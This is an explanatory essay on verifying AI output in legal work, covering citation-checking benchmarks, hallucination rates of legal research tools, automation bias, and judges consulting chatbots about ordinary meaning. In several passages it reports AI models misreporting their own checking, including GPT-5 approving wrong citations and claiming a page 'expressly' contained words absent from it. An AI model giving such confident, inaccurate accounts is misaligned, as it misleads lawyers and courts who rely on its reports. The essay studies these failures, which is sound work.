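The checker finds out whether *Harwick v. Dunmore Shipping* exists by looking it up in a database and confirming that the name, court and year all match. A working link isn't enough, because Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked a fabricated case to the real decision with the same citation, according to UNC Law Library.

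Software is good at checking whether cited cases exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* planted errors in excerpts from federal appeal briefs and gave five AI models tools for searching case law. All but the smallest model found more than 80% of the non-existent cases and mismatched names. Many of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database the models searched, which returned nothing for 132 genuine citations in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 65.9% of these as fabricated, and GPT-5 reported 25.0%. In Canada, where the free database CanLII has nearly every court judgment since 2001, one tribunal described the check as "a simple search on CanLII".

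To check the quotation, a reader opens page 214 and compares the words. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the misquotations in the same test, although they differed from the original by only a word or two. Weaker models found about half. An ordinary text search would work at least as well if the full text is available, and may be safer than asking a chatbot for a general opinion. Most of the hardest items in *Is this Citation on Point?* contained a quotation. When GPT-5 wrongly approved one of these, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time.

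Page numbers are harder to check because the official numbering comes from commercial publishers, and about a fifth of the opinions that the models retrieved in *Who Checks the Citations?* had no page numbers or no usable text. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page references.

Software is much less reliable at checking whether *Harwick* supports the claim, which requires reading the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* tested 14 versions of commercial models by giving them a passage from a legal document and the page it cited. When the page came from an unrelated case, the models detected the mismatch 93% to 100% of the time. When it came from the wrong part of the right case, they detected the mismatch 37% to 61% of the time in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

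One error that GPT-5 missed involved a court's citation of a decision about Donald Trump's Atlantic City casino for the principle that statements must be read in context. The test replaced the correct page, 364, with page 371, which describes competition among casinos. GPT-5 approved the citation and quoted a sentence about context that isn't on that page. In roughly two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5's explanation stated that the page "expressly" or "explicitly" contained words that were not there. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably have been reassured.

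Citing the wrong page is less serious than citing a case that doesn't support the claim at all, since the right passage may be a few pages away. Three legal analysts also disagreed with the test's labels 12% to 16% of the time. The other benchmark combined altered briefs with AI-written summaries of rulings, and many of the summaries were wrong. GPT-5 with search tools found 83.2% of the misrepresentations. Software can therefore catch many of these errors, but lawyers still can't safely rely on its approval without reading the cases themselves.

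Specialist products make the same kind of mistake. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender says that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools often cite real cases that do not support the principle in the answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the filer admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

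Lawyers look for contrary authority with a citator, a service that lists later decisions citing a case and flags any that overrule or criticise it. A citator search for *Harwick* should reveal the two appeal courts that refused to follow it, but not a decision that reached the opposite result without citing *Harwick*.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an error that would pass all the easier checks. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law by applying the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was real, described the standard and had a positive symbol from the citator, because no court had overruled that particular case. To catch the error, a checker had to know that the standard itself was no longer law.

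*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that tests of legal AI should count missing authorities as well as bad ones. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about whether American states have particular unemployment insurance laws, and compared the answers with a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the laws in the survey. Westlaw AI found 91%, but it also reported 596 that were not in the survey.

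The department's lawyers had missed some too, although teams of them spend more than six months compiling the survey. They listed ten states with programmes that help unemployed people start businesses. STARA, a research tool built at Stanford, found nine of those and five that the lawyers had missed. Some of the researchers had helped build STARA, but they confirmed each addition in the statutes. So even a careful human search is an imperfect standard, and software may already be useful as a second check on this step.

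### How often the tools are wrong

Magesh and colleagues also produced the best-known error rate for legal research tools. They tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, on just over 200 questions and found that each hallucinated on 17% to 33% of them. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Some vendors used a narrower definition. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim that could be accurate only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

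Those results describe the tools of 2024. LLRX's *Hallucinations by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study did not mention the newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé. More recent tests count different things, so their results can't be read as simple updates to the old figure.

| Test | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues, three legal products | A false answer, or a citation that doesn't support it | 17% to 33% of answers |
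| Afane and colleagues, Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI | A yes or no that differs from the government survey | 42% and 36% of answers |
| *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5.1 | A case that doesn't exist or has the wrong name | 6.57% of citations |

Surveying fifty states is unusually demanding, and some of the apparent errors were omissions by the government lawyers, so the high error rates in the Afane test don't mean that the products have become worse. Still, Westlaw AI's 58% accuracy is poor for a product marketed as saving hours of work, because answering yes to every question would have been right half the time.

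*Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight versions of ChatGPT released between 2023 and 2025 on the same 92 drafting requests. Around 25% of the case citations from early versions were fabricated or had the wrong name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which may partly explain the rise.

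Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a 2025 report on legal research, compared four AI products with experienced lawyers working without generative AI. Both groups answered 200 questions, and evaluators scored the answers without knowing who had written them. The products were 78% to 81% accurate. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, they got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and neither Westlaw nor Lexis took part, so the tested products may be better than average. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lowered their scores. Even so, a firm deciding how much to check an AI memo can expect to find mistakes in a colleague's memo too.

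A tool's record on one attempt can also be misleading. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test by Google researchers, gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. These figures don't carry over to legal reading, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers involved images. Still, the gap shows why a lawyer who has tried a tool once on a question shouldn't assume that it will handle a slightly different one.

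### How often people miss the errors

A checker who relies on software is prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) notes that this includes both accepting the machine's errors and overlooking problems it missed.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), a much-cited paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, tested how often people catch a computer aid's mistakes. Eighty students did a simulated flight task that included watching gauges, and half had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them were accurate.

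Experienced professionals catch more AI errors than less experienced ones, but perhaps fewer than they would hope. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 45.5%. Reading a scan is very different from reading a legal brief, and a lawyer can look up the answer, but the study shows that wrong suggestions can often mislead even experienced specialists doing their ordinary work.

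Evidence about lawyers is less direct. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) sorts the legal AI studies it reviewed into four groups: hallucinations in general models, errors in commercial tools, preferences between AI and human answers, and citation checking. None of these studies measures how often lawyers miss mistakes when reviewing AI drafts.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 127 law students, gives partial evidence of how often checking fails. The students did six legal tasks, sometimes with a general reasoning model from OpenAI, sometimes with a legal tool that retrieves sources, and sometimes without AI. Both kinds of AI made them considerably faster. Work done with the general model contained more hallucinations, while work done with the legal tool had about as many as work done without AI. Each hallucination in the finished work was one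 that a student had failed to remove. But the trial doesn't show what share of errors the students missed, because nobody planted a known number of them.

Coming across a fabricated citation may make people more careful. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students, and those who had come across fabricated citations reported checking more often. Their reports may not match what they did, and the link could also run the other way, since students who check more are more likely to find fabrications.

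Translation researchers were studying planted errors as early as 2005, when Lynne Bowker ran a small pilot study with student translators. Some used software that suggests sentences from earlier translations, and for one group she put mistakes into the stored sentences. Students with the software worked faster than those without it, but they were not critical enough of its suggestions and left planted mistakes in their translations. The software did not use modern AI, whose mistakes are usually more fluent and probably harder to spot.

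Professionals also seem to correct machine drafts incompletely. Vardaro, Schaeffer and Hansen-Schirra (2019) examined texts from the German department of the European Commission's translation service, where a post-editor corrects the machine translation and a reviser then corrects the post-edited text. If the post-editor had fixed a mistranslation in a sentence, the reviser was likely to fix another in the same sentence. The researchers suggest that the machine's wording had influenced the post-editors, much as CEATL fears. The finding also shows the value of a second reader, whom the current post-editing standard doesn't require.

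Software can help reviewers without making the decision for them. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) assumes that summaries of witness testimony will contain errors, and aims to point reviewers to omissions and unsupported claims. This could help them miss fewer errors, though the flight experiment suggests that they may stop looking at anything the software hasn't marked.

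### The chance that an error survives

Even a good checker can leave a brief with a mistake in it, because a brief contains many citations. Let *e* be the share of citations that are wrong, *m* the share of wrong citations that the checker misses, and *n* the number of citations. A given citation is both wrong and missed with probability *e* × *m*. The chance that at least one error survives is

P = 1 − (1 − e × m)ⁿ

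Suppose a brief has 30 citations, 10% of them are wrong, and the checker misses 20% of errors. Then *e* × *m* is 0.02, and P is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. The table also covers a more accurate tool, with the same checker and with one who has become less attentive. All these rates are invented, but the two wrong-citation rates fall on either side of the 6.57% for GPT-5.1.

| Citations wrong | Errors each checker misses | One checker | Two independent checkers |
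|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 45% | 11% |
| 2% | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 2% | 60% | 30% | 19% |

A tool that makes a fifth as many errors reduces the risk from 45% to 11% if the checker stays equally alert. If the checker starts missing 60% of errors, more than half of that improvement disappears. An unchecked brief from the better tool would carry the same 45% risk as a checked brief from the worse one.

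People miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had 12 people look for tools in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. The fivefold drop in frequency from a half to a tenth slightly more than doubled the miss rate. If checking citations followed the same pattern, a miss rate of 20% would rise to about 46% rather than 60%, and the risk for the better AI tool would be 24%. Reading is slower and more deliberate than glancing at a scan, so the real effect might be smaller. Even with a 60% miss rate, the better AI tool would still produce the safer brief.

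The formula assumes that one error doesn't make others more likely. Real errors tend to cluster, because a tool that misunderstands a legal doctrine may get every citation on it wrong. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) helps show how much this matters. It reports tests of eight systems that retrieve legal texts and then answer from them. On European data protection law, the best system averaged 1.5% unsupported claims per answer, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one, because an average answer made about 18 claims.

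The researchers counted 51 unsupported claims in 30 of the 149 answers. If the claims had been scattered at random across answers of equal length, about 43 answers would have contained at least one. Assuming that errors occur independently would therefore have overstated the number of faulty answers, partly because some answers were much longer than others. The same assumption would overstate the number of faulty briefs if errors in briefs cluster, but each faulty brief would contain more errors. Many of the unsupported claims were not false. When the researchers counted only claims that contradicted the correct answer, the share of answers with an error fell to 10.7%.

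A second checker helps most when the two people tend to miss different errors. If each independently misses 20% of errors, together they miss only 4%, which reduces the risk in the first example from 45% to 11%. But the errors one person misses are usually subtle, and a colleague who went to the same law school and knows the first checker approved the brief may miss them too. If the second checker catches only half of what the first missed, the risk is 26%. It makes sense to give them different jobs, with one comparing quotations and the other researching the legal question from scratch without having seen the brief's argument.

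Opposing lawyers also check citations in court, but they don't always catch fabrications. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer for fabricated citations but refused to award any of the money to the other side. According to *Is this Citation on Point?*, the opposing lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fabrications and apparently learned of them only when the court raised the matter. Software can catch some of the errors that lawyers and courts miss. Charlotin describes a Kansas case from January 2026 in which the court did not establish whether a brief contained hallucinations. His own citation checker, which he offers to demonstrate to prospective users, found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations.

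### When checking costs more than the AI saved

Suppose AI saves a lawyer six hours on a brief with 30 citations. Checking the citations cancels that saving if each one takes 12 minutes. Looking up each case and comparing the quotation might take five minutes, which leaves three and a half hours saved. If the lawyer spends another ten minutes on each case to see whether it supports the claim, the brief takes an hour and a half longer than it would have without AI, even before anyone searches for contrary authority.

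How much time AI saves a lawyer after checking depends heavily on who chose the sources. A lawyer who picks 30 familiar cases and asks AI to draft an argument around them has already done most of the reading, so checking is quick. If the AI picks the cases, the lawyer has to read all of them for the first time, which cancels much of the apparent saving. Similarly, a translator who checks every sentence of an AI draft against the original saves mainly typing, and a historian who checks every line of an AI transcription against the manuscript may save very little time.

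Software can do the simpler checks, but people have to spend time investigating its false alarms. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, GPT-5 found the most errors, 84.4%, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Errors are rarer in real briefs than in the test, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning and an instruction to check the page itself had one of the best results at detecting citations to the wrong page of a court opinion. It caught 73.2% of them but also rejected 19.5% of correct citations. If 20 citations in 1,000 were wrong, it would flag about 15 of those and 191 correct ones, so a lawyer would investigate about 14 flags for each real error. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, but a checker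 still needs a very low rate of false alarms to be useful when errors are rare.

Full checking is even harder for longer documents. The longest brief collected for *Who Checks the Citations?* had more than 1,000 citations. At five minutes each, just looking up the cases and comparing quotations would take over 80 hours. Checking only a sample, as the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows for contract summaries, doesn't suit a court filing.

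Lawyers have told courts that they didn't check AI citations because they lacked the time. A lawyer who skips the reading saves the six hours, at least until an error comes to light, and leaves the checking to the opposing lawyers and the judge's clerks. AI may save no time on legal research for a lawyer who must read 30 unfamiliar cases to file the brief responsibly, though it may still help with the prose.

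## May a court ask an AI what a text means?

Lawyers can cite every source correctly and still disagree about what a word in a contract or statute means. American judges usually settle such disputes by the word's ordinary meaning, which is what a typical speaker would understand by it. They assume that people who have to follow a legal text mostly read it as everyday language, unless something in it signals a technical sense.

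Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to answer these questions. Courts rarely have the time or money for that. Judges instead rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and occasionally on a corpus, a searchable collection of texts that shows how people use a word. All of these leave room for choice. A dictionary may list five senses without indicating which one fits, a corpus depends on which texts its compilers included, and a judge is only one speaker, with far more education than most.

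Since 2024 a few judges have also asked chatbots what a text means. If a chatbot presents a disputed reading as settled, the judge can't find that error by looking up a citation.

### Judge Newsom's two experiments

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, had to decide whether an insurer should have covered James Snell, a contractor who had installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's backyard. A child was later injured on it. Snell's policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word.

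Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionary definitions of "landscaping" unhelpful. Some required plants or an improvement in appearance, but he had once regraded his own yard for purely practical reasons and considered that landscaping. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer included paths and fences, and covered both practical and aesthetic purposes. When the clerk asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard answered that it depended on the definition and that there was no right or wrong answer.

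None of this affected the result, because Snell had stated in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. Newsom agreed with the decision and wrote a concurrence, which binds nobody, to propose that judges consider using language models alongside dictionaries.

His main argument is that models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, from novels to comment threads, so their predictions should reflect how people use words. Models also take context into account and cost little to use. A judge can publish the exact questions and answers, whereas judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) reports that supporters hope this would leave judges less room to pick a convenient definition.

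Newsom tried again in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier across a shop counter, without touching him, in a robbery that lasted about a minute. The trial judge lengthened his sentence after finding that he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Dictionaries define each word but not the phrase. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same question ten times each. The 30 answers differed in length and examples, but he found that they consistently required bodily contact or some device or instrument. Judge Robin Rosenbaum had reached much the same interpretation by combining dictionary definitions. The court still upheld the sentence because precedent required it.

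The variation between answers worried Newsom at first, but he came to see it as a strength because people stopped on the street would also give slightly different definitions with a common core. However, this variation is weak evidence of how far real speakers disagree. Much of it comes from a setting that makes a model choose its words partly at random, so asking again mostly shows how many ways the model can phrase one prediction.

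The definitions also did not settle the hard part of the case, since a lawyer for either side could have quoted them. Many of Claude's answers included confining someone to a specific space, and the trial judge had found that Deleon's gun "restrained the victim to the space where he was standing".

### A dog, a Dodge and guidance for judges

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals used ChatGPT to argue about common knowledge, not the meaning of a word. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car on a 98°F (37°C) day, with the windows open a few inches. The court voted two to one to overturn her cruelty conviction because prosecutors had not proved how hot the car became or that the dog showed signs of heat distress. Judge Joshua Deahl, dissenting, thought most people would know that the dog was in danger, and he tested this on ChatGPT. The majority replied with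 its own question, based on an earlier case about a stolen car.

| Question to ChatGPT | Asked by | Answer | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it harmful to leave a dog in a car for 80 minutes at 98°F, windows slightly open? | Deahl | Yes, very | Not proved |
| Is it harmful to leave a German shepherd outside for five hours at 25°F? | Deahl | It depends | Not proved, in a 1970 case |
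| How much was a clean, working 2002 Dodge Intrepid worth in 2012? | The majority | Probably $3,000 to $5,000 | Not proved to be worth $1,000, in an earlier case |
| Would you say, beyond a reasonable doubt, that it was worth more than $1,000? | Deahl | Probably, but it depends on condition and mileage | The same earlier case |

Both questions about the Dodge were fair, but one side asked for a price and the other for a degree of certainty, and each got an answer that suited its argument. Deahl admitted that ChatGPT is not a good proxy for common knowledge, since it could name the forty-first element of the periodic table. He claimed only that a statement is somewhat more likely to be common knowledge if it is true.

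Judge Howard joined the majority but also commented on judges' use of AI. He approved of what both colleagues had done because neither had delegated the decision. He was more worried about confidentiality. A judge who uploads briefs to a tool that trains on its users' data could reveal who will hear a case before the court announces it, or leak part of a draft decision.

Official guidance has been similarly cautious. Interim guidance for the American federal courts, issued in July 2025, warned against delegating core judicial functions to AI and told users to verify AI output. That October, two federal judges told a senator that their staff had used AI to draft orders that contained serious errors. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in 2025, advises against using chatbots for legal research or analysis. It also says that judges don't generally have to describe the preparatory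 work behind a judgment, so an English judge would not usually have to disclose questions and answers like the ones Newsom published in full.

### Do the answers depend on the wording?

Newsom acknowledged that a question's wording can change a model's answer, and recommended trying several wordings and reporting the results. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation? Don't Take Their Word for It*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the questions from *Snell* and *Deleon* and got the opposite answers. They were looking for wordings that would do this, so their test doesn't show how common the problem is.

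Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) used 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes, and the answers again varied considerably. But an AI model wrote the paraphrases, and some of them changed more than the style.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more controlled test. The researchers gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes and asked whether each loss was covered, using nine wordings of the question. Some wordings reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. All nine wordings produced the same answer in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Three models gave the same answer to every dispute when asked the plainest version of the question.

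These figures make the better models look worse than they were. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Most of the other models were small or had little training beyond predicting text. Purushothama and colleagues chose them because Newsom's argument relies on the amount of text that models learn from. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is *not* covered.

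Newer models largely lack this weakness. In a 2026 follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to changes in wording when it reasoned before answering. *Speaking of Language* (2026) likewise reports that the leading commercial models are less sensitive to framing than smaller ones. A lawyer can still try 20 wordings and report the most favourable answer, but this is less likely to work with these models.

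### Do the answers match what people think?

A model could give the same answer every time and still differ from ordinary speakers' judgments. Purushothama and colleagues compared their models with an earlier survey in which more than 1,300 American English speakers judged the same 138 disputes, about 30 per dispute. With the question wording that worked best, GPT-4 accounted for 60% of the variation between disputes in the share of people who thought the loss was covered. It predicted the majority's view 83% of the time, but only after the researchers had used the survey to choose the best cutoff between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

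One of GPT-4's misses involved an artist who filled her upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered damage from water that suddenly escaped from an "internal source", and gave a burst pipe as one example. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the people surveyed agreed, presumably because paint isn't water.

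Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong about one time in six defeats its purpose. Whether it does depends on how well judges do without it. Eric Martínez compared models, judges, lawyers and laypeople on disputes from real American cases. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the disputes, and he concluded that models can match the lay consensus at least as well as the courts do. Comparing models with courts is fairer than considering a model's error rate alone, because judges using dictionaries also misjudge what ordinary people think.

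*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also takes a favourable view of models, and usefully compares them with individual people. It recalculated Choi's data on people's answers to questions such as whether a taco is a sandwich. Three leading models from 2025 differed from the average human answer by 20 to 24 percentage points, and a typical individual differed by 21 to 23. Asking one of these models was about as informative as asking one person. If people's errors are independent, averaging 30 people would reduce the gap to about four points, so even a small survey would have been much better.

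Asking several models, as Newsom suggests, would help less than asking several people. *Generative Gap Filling* found that models' answers agree much more than people's do, and treats this as reassuring. But agreement makes an answer more reliable only if the models tend to make different mistakes. If three models all give the answer that the paint is covered, the second and third answers add almost nothing to the first.

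Stronger models have not clearly solved this problem. Petersen and colleagues collected new human answers and found that GPT-5 still matched them poorly, even when its answers were stable. However, *Generative Gap Filling* cites work by Johannes Kruse that accurately simulated the answers of 2,835 people to questions about ordinary meaning. Some of the better models released since GPT-5 may do well on the insurance disputes. But greater ability won't necessarily help, because a model that reasons more carefully about a policy might read it more like an insurance lawyer and less like a customer.

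A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how divided people are. If 55 of 100 speakers would call the trampoline "landscaping," the word has no clear ordinary meaning in that case, and a court should probably turn to other evidence. Bard's answer that it depended on the definition may have been more accurate than ChatGPT's yes, though less convenient.

### What did the model learn from?

Developers seldom publish exactly what text they train a model on. Newsom replies that few judges know how editors compile a dictionary either, and that both dictionaries and models are good enough to be useful. He also thinks it would be very hard for a litigant to tamper with hundreds of billions of words of training text.

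Purushothama and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that models may rely more on what people write *about* words, in dictionaries and online discussions, than on how people use them. The answers in *Snell* seem to fit this, and Newsom may have received Wikipedia's definition of landscaping from both chatbots as well as from Snell's brief. The brief quoted Wikipedia's definition as "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT's definition began with "altering the visible features of an area of land", and Bard's with "modifying the visible features of an area of land".

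The training text also leaves out much of what people say offline, which could under-represent poor and rural speakers. Newsom takes this seriously but points out that dictionaries rely on written sources too. He found a small example of the problem when ChatGPT mentioned only the sled as a meaning of "toboggan", a word that means a knitted hat in parts of the American South.

Old texts are harder still. Courts generally give the words of a statute passed in, say, 1868 the meaning they had then, but a chatbot trained mostly on recent writing could easily give the modern meaning. Developers could address this by training models only on texts from the period, but a more capable general chatbot wouldn't necessarily keep the two meanings apart.

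### The same error in many courts

A popular model's mistake about paint could affect every court that asks the model about it, whereas an eccentric judge affects only the cases in one courtroom. Such a mistake could also spread beyond courts. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) told lawyers that AI definitions may influence how courts interpret policies, which gives insurers a reason to check their drafts against the same chatbots.

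Supporters can reply that courts already rely on the same few dictionaries, and that two people with identical policies should get the same result. A shared error is also easier to correct once somebody finds it.

Courts often discover errors by disagreeing. In *Deleon*, Rosenbaum counted four other federal appeals courts that applied "physically restrained" as broadly as her own, and cited at least four that required more than pointing a gun and giving an order. She used this split to argue that her court should reconsider its position. If all of these courts had followed one model from the start, they might have agreed on the wrong reading, and there would have been no split to cite. Better models would make shared errors rarer, but the remaining errors might last longer if judges trusted the models more.

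### Who has the authority to decide?

Even if a model matched surveys of ordinary speakers perfectly, critics could object that it has no authority to say what the law means. A judge holds public office and must give reasons, and the judge's rulings can be appealed. Muslim scholars allow only a qualified mufti to issue a fatwa, partly because someone has to bear responsibility for it.

The usual reply is that judges often quote dictionaries, whose editors have no public authority either, and that the judge who signs the opinion is still responsible for it. This reply is convincing when the judge is looking for a fact about usage. Fish would say that meaning depends on an interpretive community. The ordinary-meaning rule already specifies which community counts, so a survey of that community could in principle prove the model wrong. But a survey can't determine whether a judge should follow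 a precedent that would produce an unjust result.

*Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, tested GPT-4o on a question of that kind, using a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. Different versions of the case made the defendant more or less sympathetic, and made the lower court's decision consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, much as law students had been. Instructions meant to make it behave more like a judge had no effect. In a 2026 follow-up about which state's law governed a car accident, GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while federal judges did so about half the time.

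Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning that it applies rules without regard to how sympathetic the parties are. Judges are supposed to follow the law, so the models may have been better judges than the humans. That depends on whether the human judges were being careless or using their discretion well, and the experiments can't distinguish the two. The human judges also knew that nobody's freedom or money was at stake. A more capable model wouldn't settle the matter, because people disagree about how much discretion a judge should have.

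Several authorities therefore allow AI to assist judges but not to replace them. In August 2024 Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a ruling by a judge who had consulted ChatGPT about an autistic child's medical fees. It let the ruling stand because he had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot, and it said judges must be open about such use. Under the European Union's AI Act, systems that help courts interpret the law are classed as high-risk, and the Act's preamble says a human must still make the final decision. These rules are hard to enforce, because a judge who asks a chatbot before deciding may not know how much the answer influenced the decision.

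The parties should also be able to challenge the evidence. If an insurer commissioned a survey on the word "landscaping", the policyholder's lawyer could cross-examine the expert about who took part and what they were asked. Snell and Ross apparently had no such opportunity, because the chatbot queries came from the judges and appeared in the published opinions. A court could instead have both sides agree on the models and the wording of the queries beforehand, then let them argue about the answers.

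## Does relying on AI weaken the skills needed to check it?

A judge who asks a chatbot about a contract, or a lawyer who asks one to summarize a case, has to notice when the answer is wrong. If Pope Leo is right that an unused mind weakens like an unused muscle, people who rely on AI will gradually get worse at catching its mistakes.

### Three kinds of loss

Experts can lose a skill because they stop using it. Novices can fail to acquire it, which Ke and colleagues (2026), writing about medical education, call "never-skilling". A profession can also stop training successors because AI does the work that juniors used to learn from. This could happen even if AI harmed nobody's learning, since people who aren't hired don't get the chance to learn.

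| Effect | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Experts lose a skill | Tests of the same experienced people without AI, before and after they start using it, alongside colleagues who never use it |
| Novices never acquire it | A trial that assigns trainees at random to learn with or without AI, then tests them all without it months or years later |
| A profession stops training successors | The number of juniors that firms hire, the work they do and how many can later do senior work, compared between firms that adopted AI early and late |

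*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) sorts studies partly by whether they assigned AI use at random and whether they tested learning without AI access. It also describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments that allowed AI than on supervised exams without it. The gap doesn't show that AI harmed their learning, because the assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing.

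To test checking directly, researchers would train one group with AI and another without it for a year, then give both groups AI drafts containing all four kinds of error and count how many each group caught. None of the studies below did this. Most tested whether people could do the work themselves, which is probably related to checking but isn't the same skill.

### Law students without their AI

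The first trials with law students measured only the work they did while using AI, so they don't show whether the students became better or worse at working alone. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The 2025 trial with 127 students, described earlier, tested newer tools in the same way.

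Four law professors at the University of Minnesota tested this in autumn 2025 and published the results in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year students played the role of a junior lawyer. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the students' four tasks. They first had 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar point of property law and write a memo summarising the rule. One group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other worked without AI. Both groups then worked without AI on a closed-book test of six multiple-choice questions, followed by a second memo, in which they had up to an hour to apply the rule to new facts. Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

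According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, AI improved the first memos by 50% to 70%, and the students who had used it also wrote better second memos without it. The four professors had predicted that these students would do worse once they lost the AI. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four, said in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage on the second memo disappears after adjusting for the quality of the first. He concludes that AI helped the students understand the law and that this understanding carried over to the second memo.

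Better notes could also explain the result. The students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so the AI group had a better summary of the law to work from. That would have helped them even if they understood the law no better than the other students, and the adjustment doesn't separate the two explanations. The closed-book questions are a better test of comprehension, and the professors found no sign that using AI had reduced it. That is reassuring, but there were only six questions.

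In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader suggested that the group without AI had been too rushed to absorb the sources. One of the professors replied that the sources were only 12 pages long, that they had tested the time limit beforehand, and that this group used 69 of the 75 minutes on average. But an average so close to the limit could also mean many students wanted longer. AI may therefore have helped partly by saving time, as it would in a busy firm.

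The AI group also followed instructions to upload the sources, ask Gemini for the rule, and then read the sources themselves, check the answer and ask about anything unclear. The trial is therefore weak evidence about students who copy the answer without checking it.

The final task is the most relevant to checking. Gemini improved many of the weaker memos but made some of the strongest ones worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with little time left accepted changes that blurred their own careful wording. They had written these memos only minutes earlier and knew what each sentence was meant to say. This looks more like fatigue and automation bias than deskilling, because the same students had just shown they could do the analysis well.

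### Reading and learning with AI

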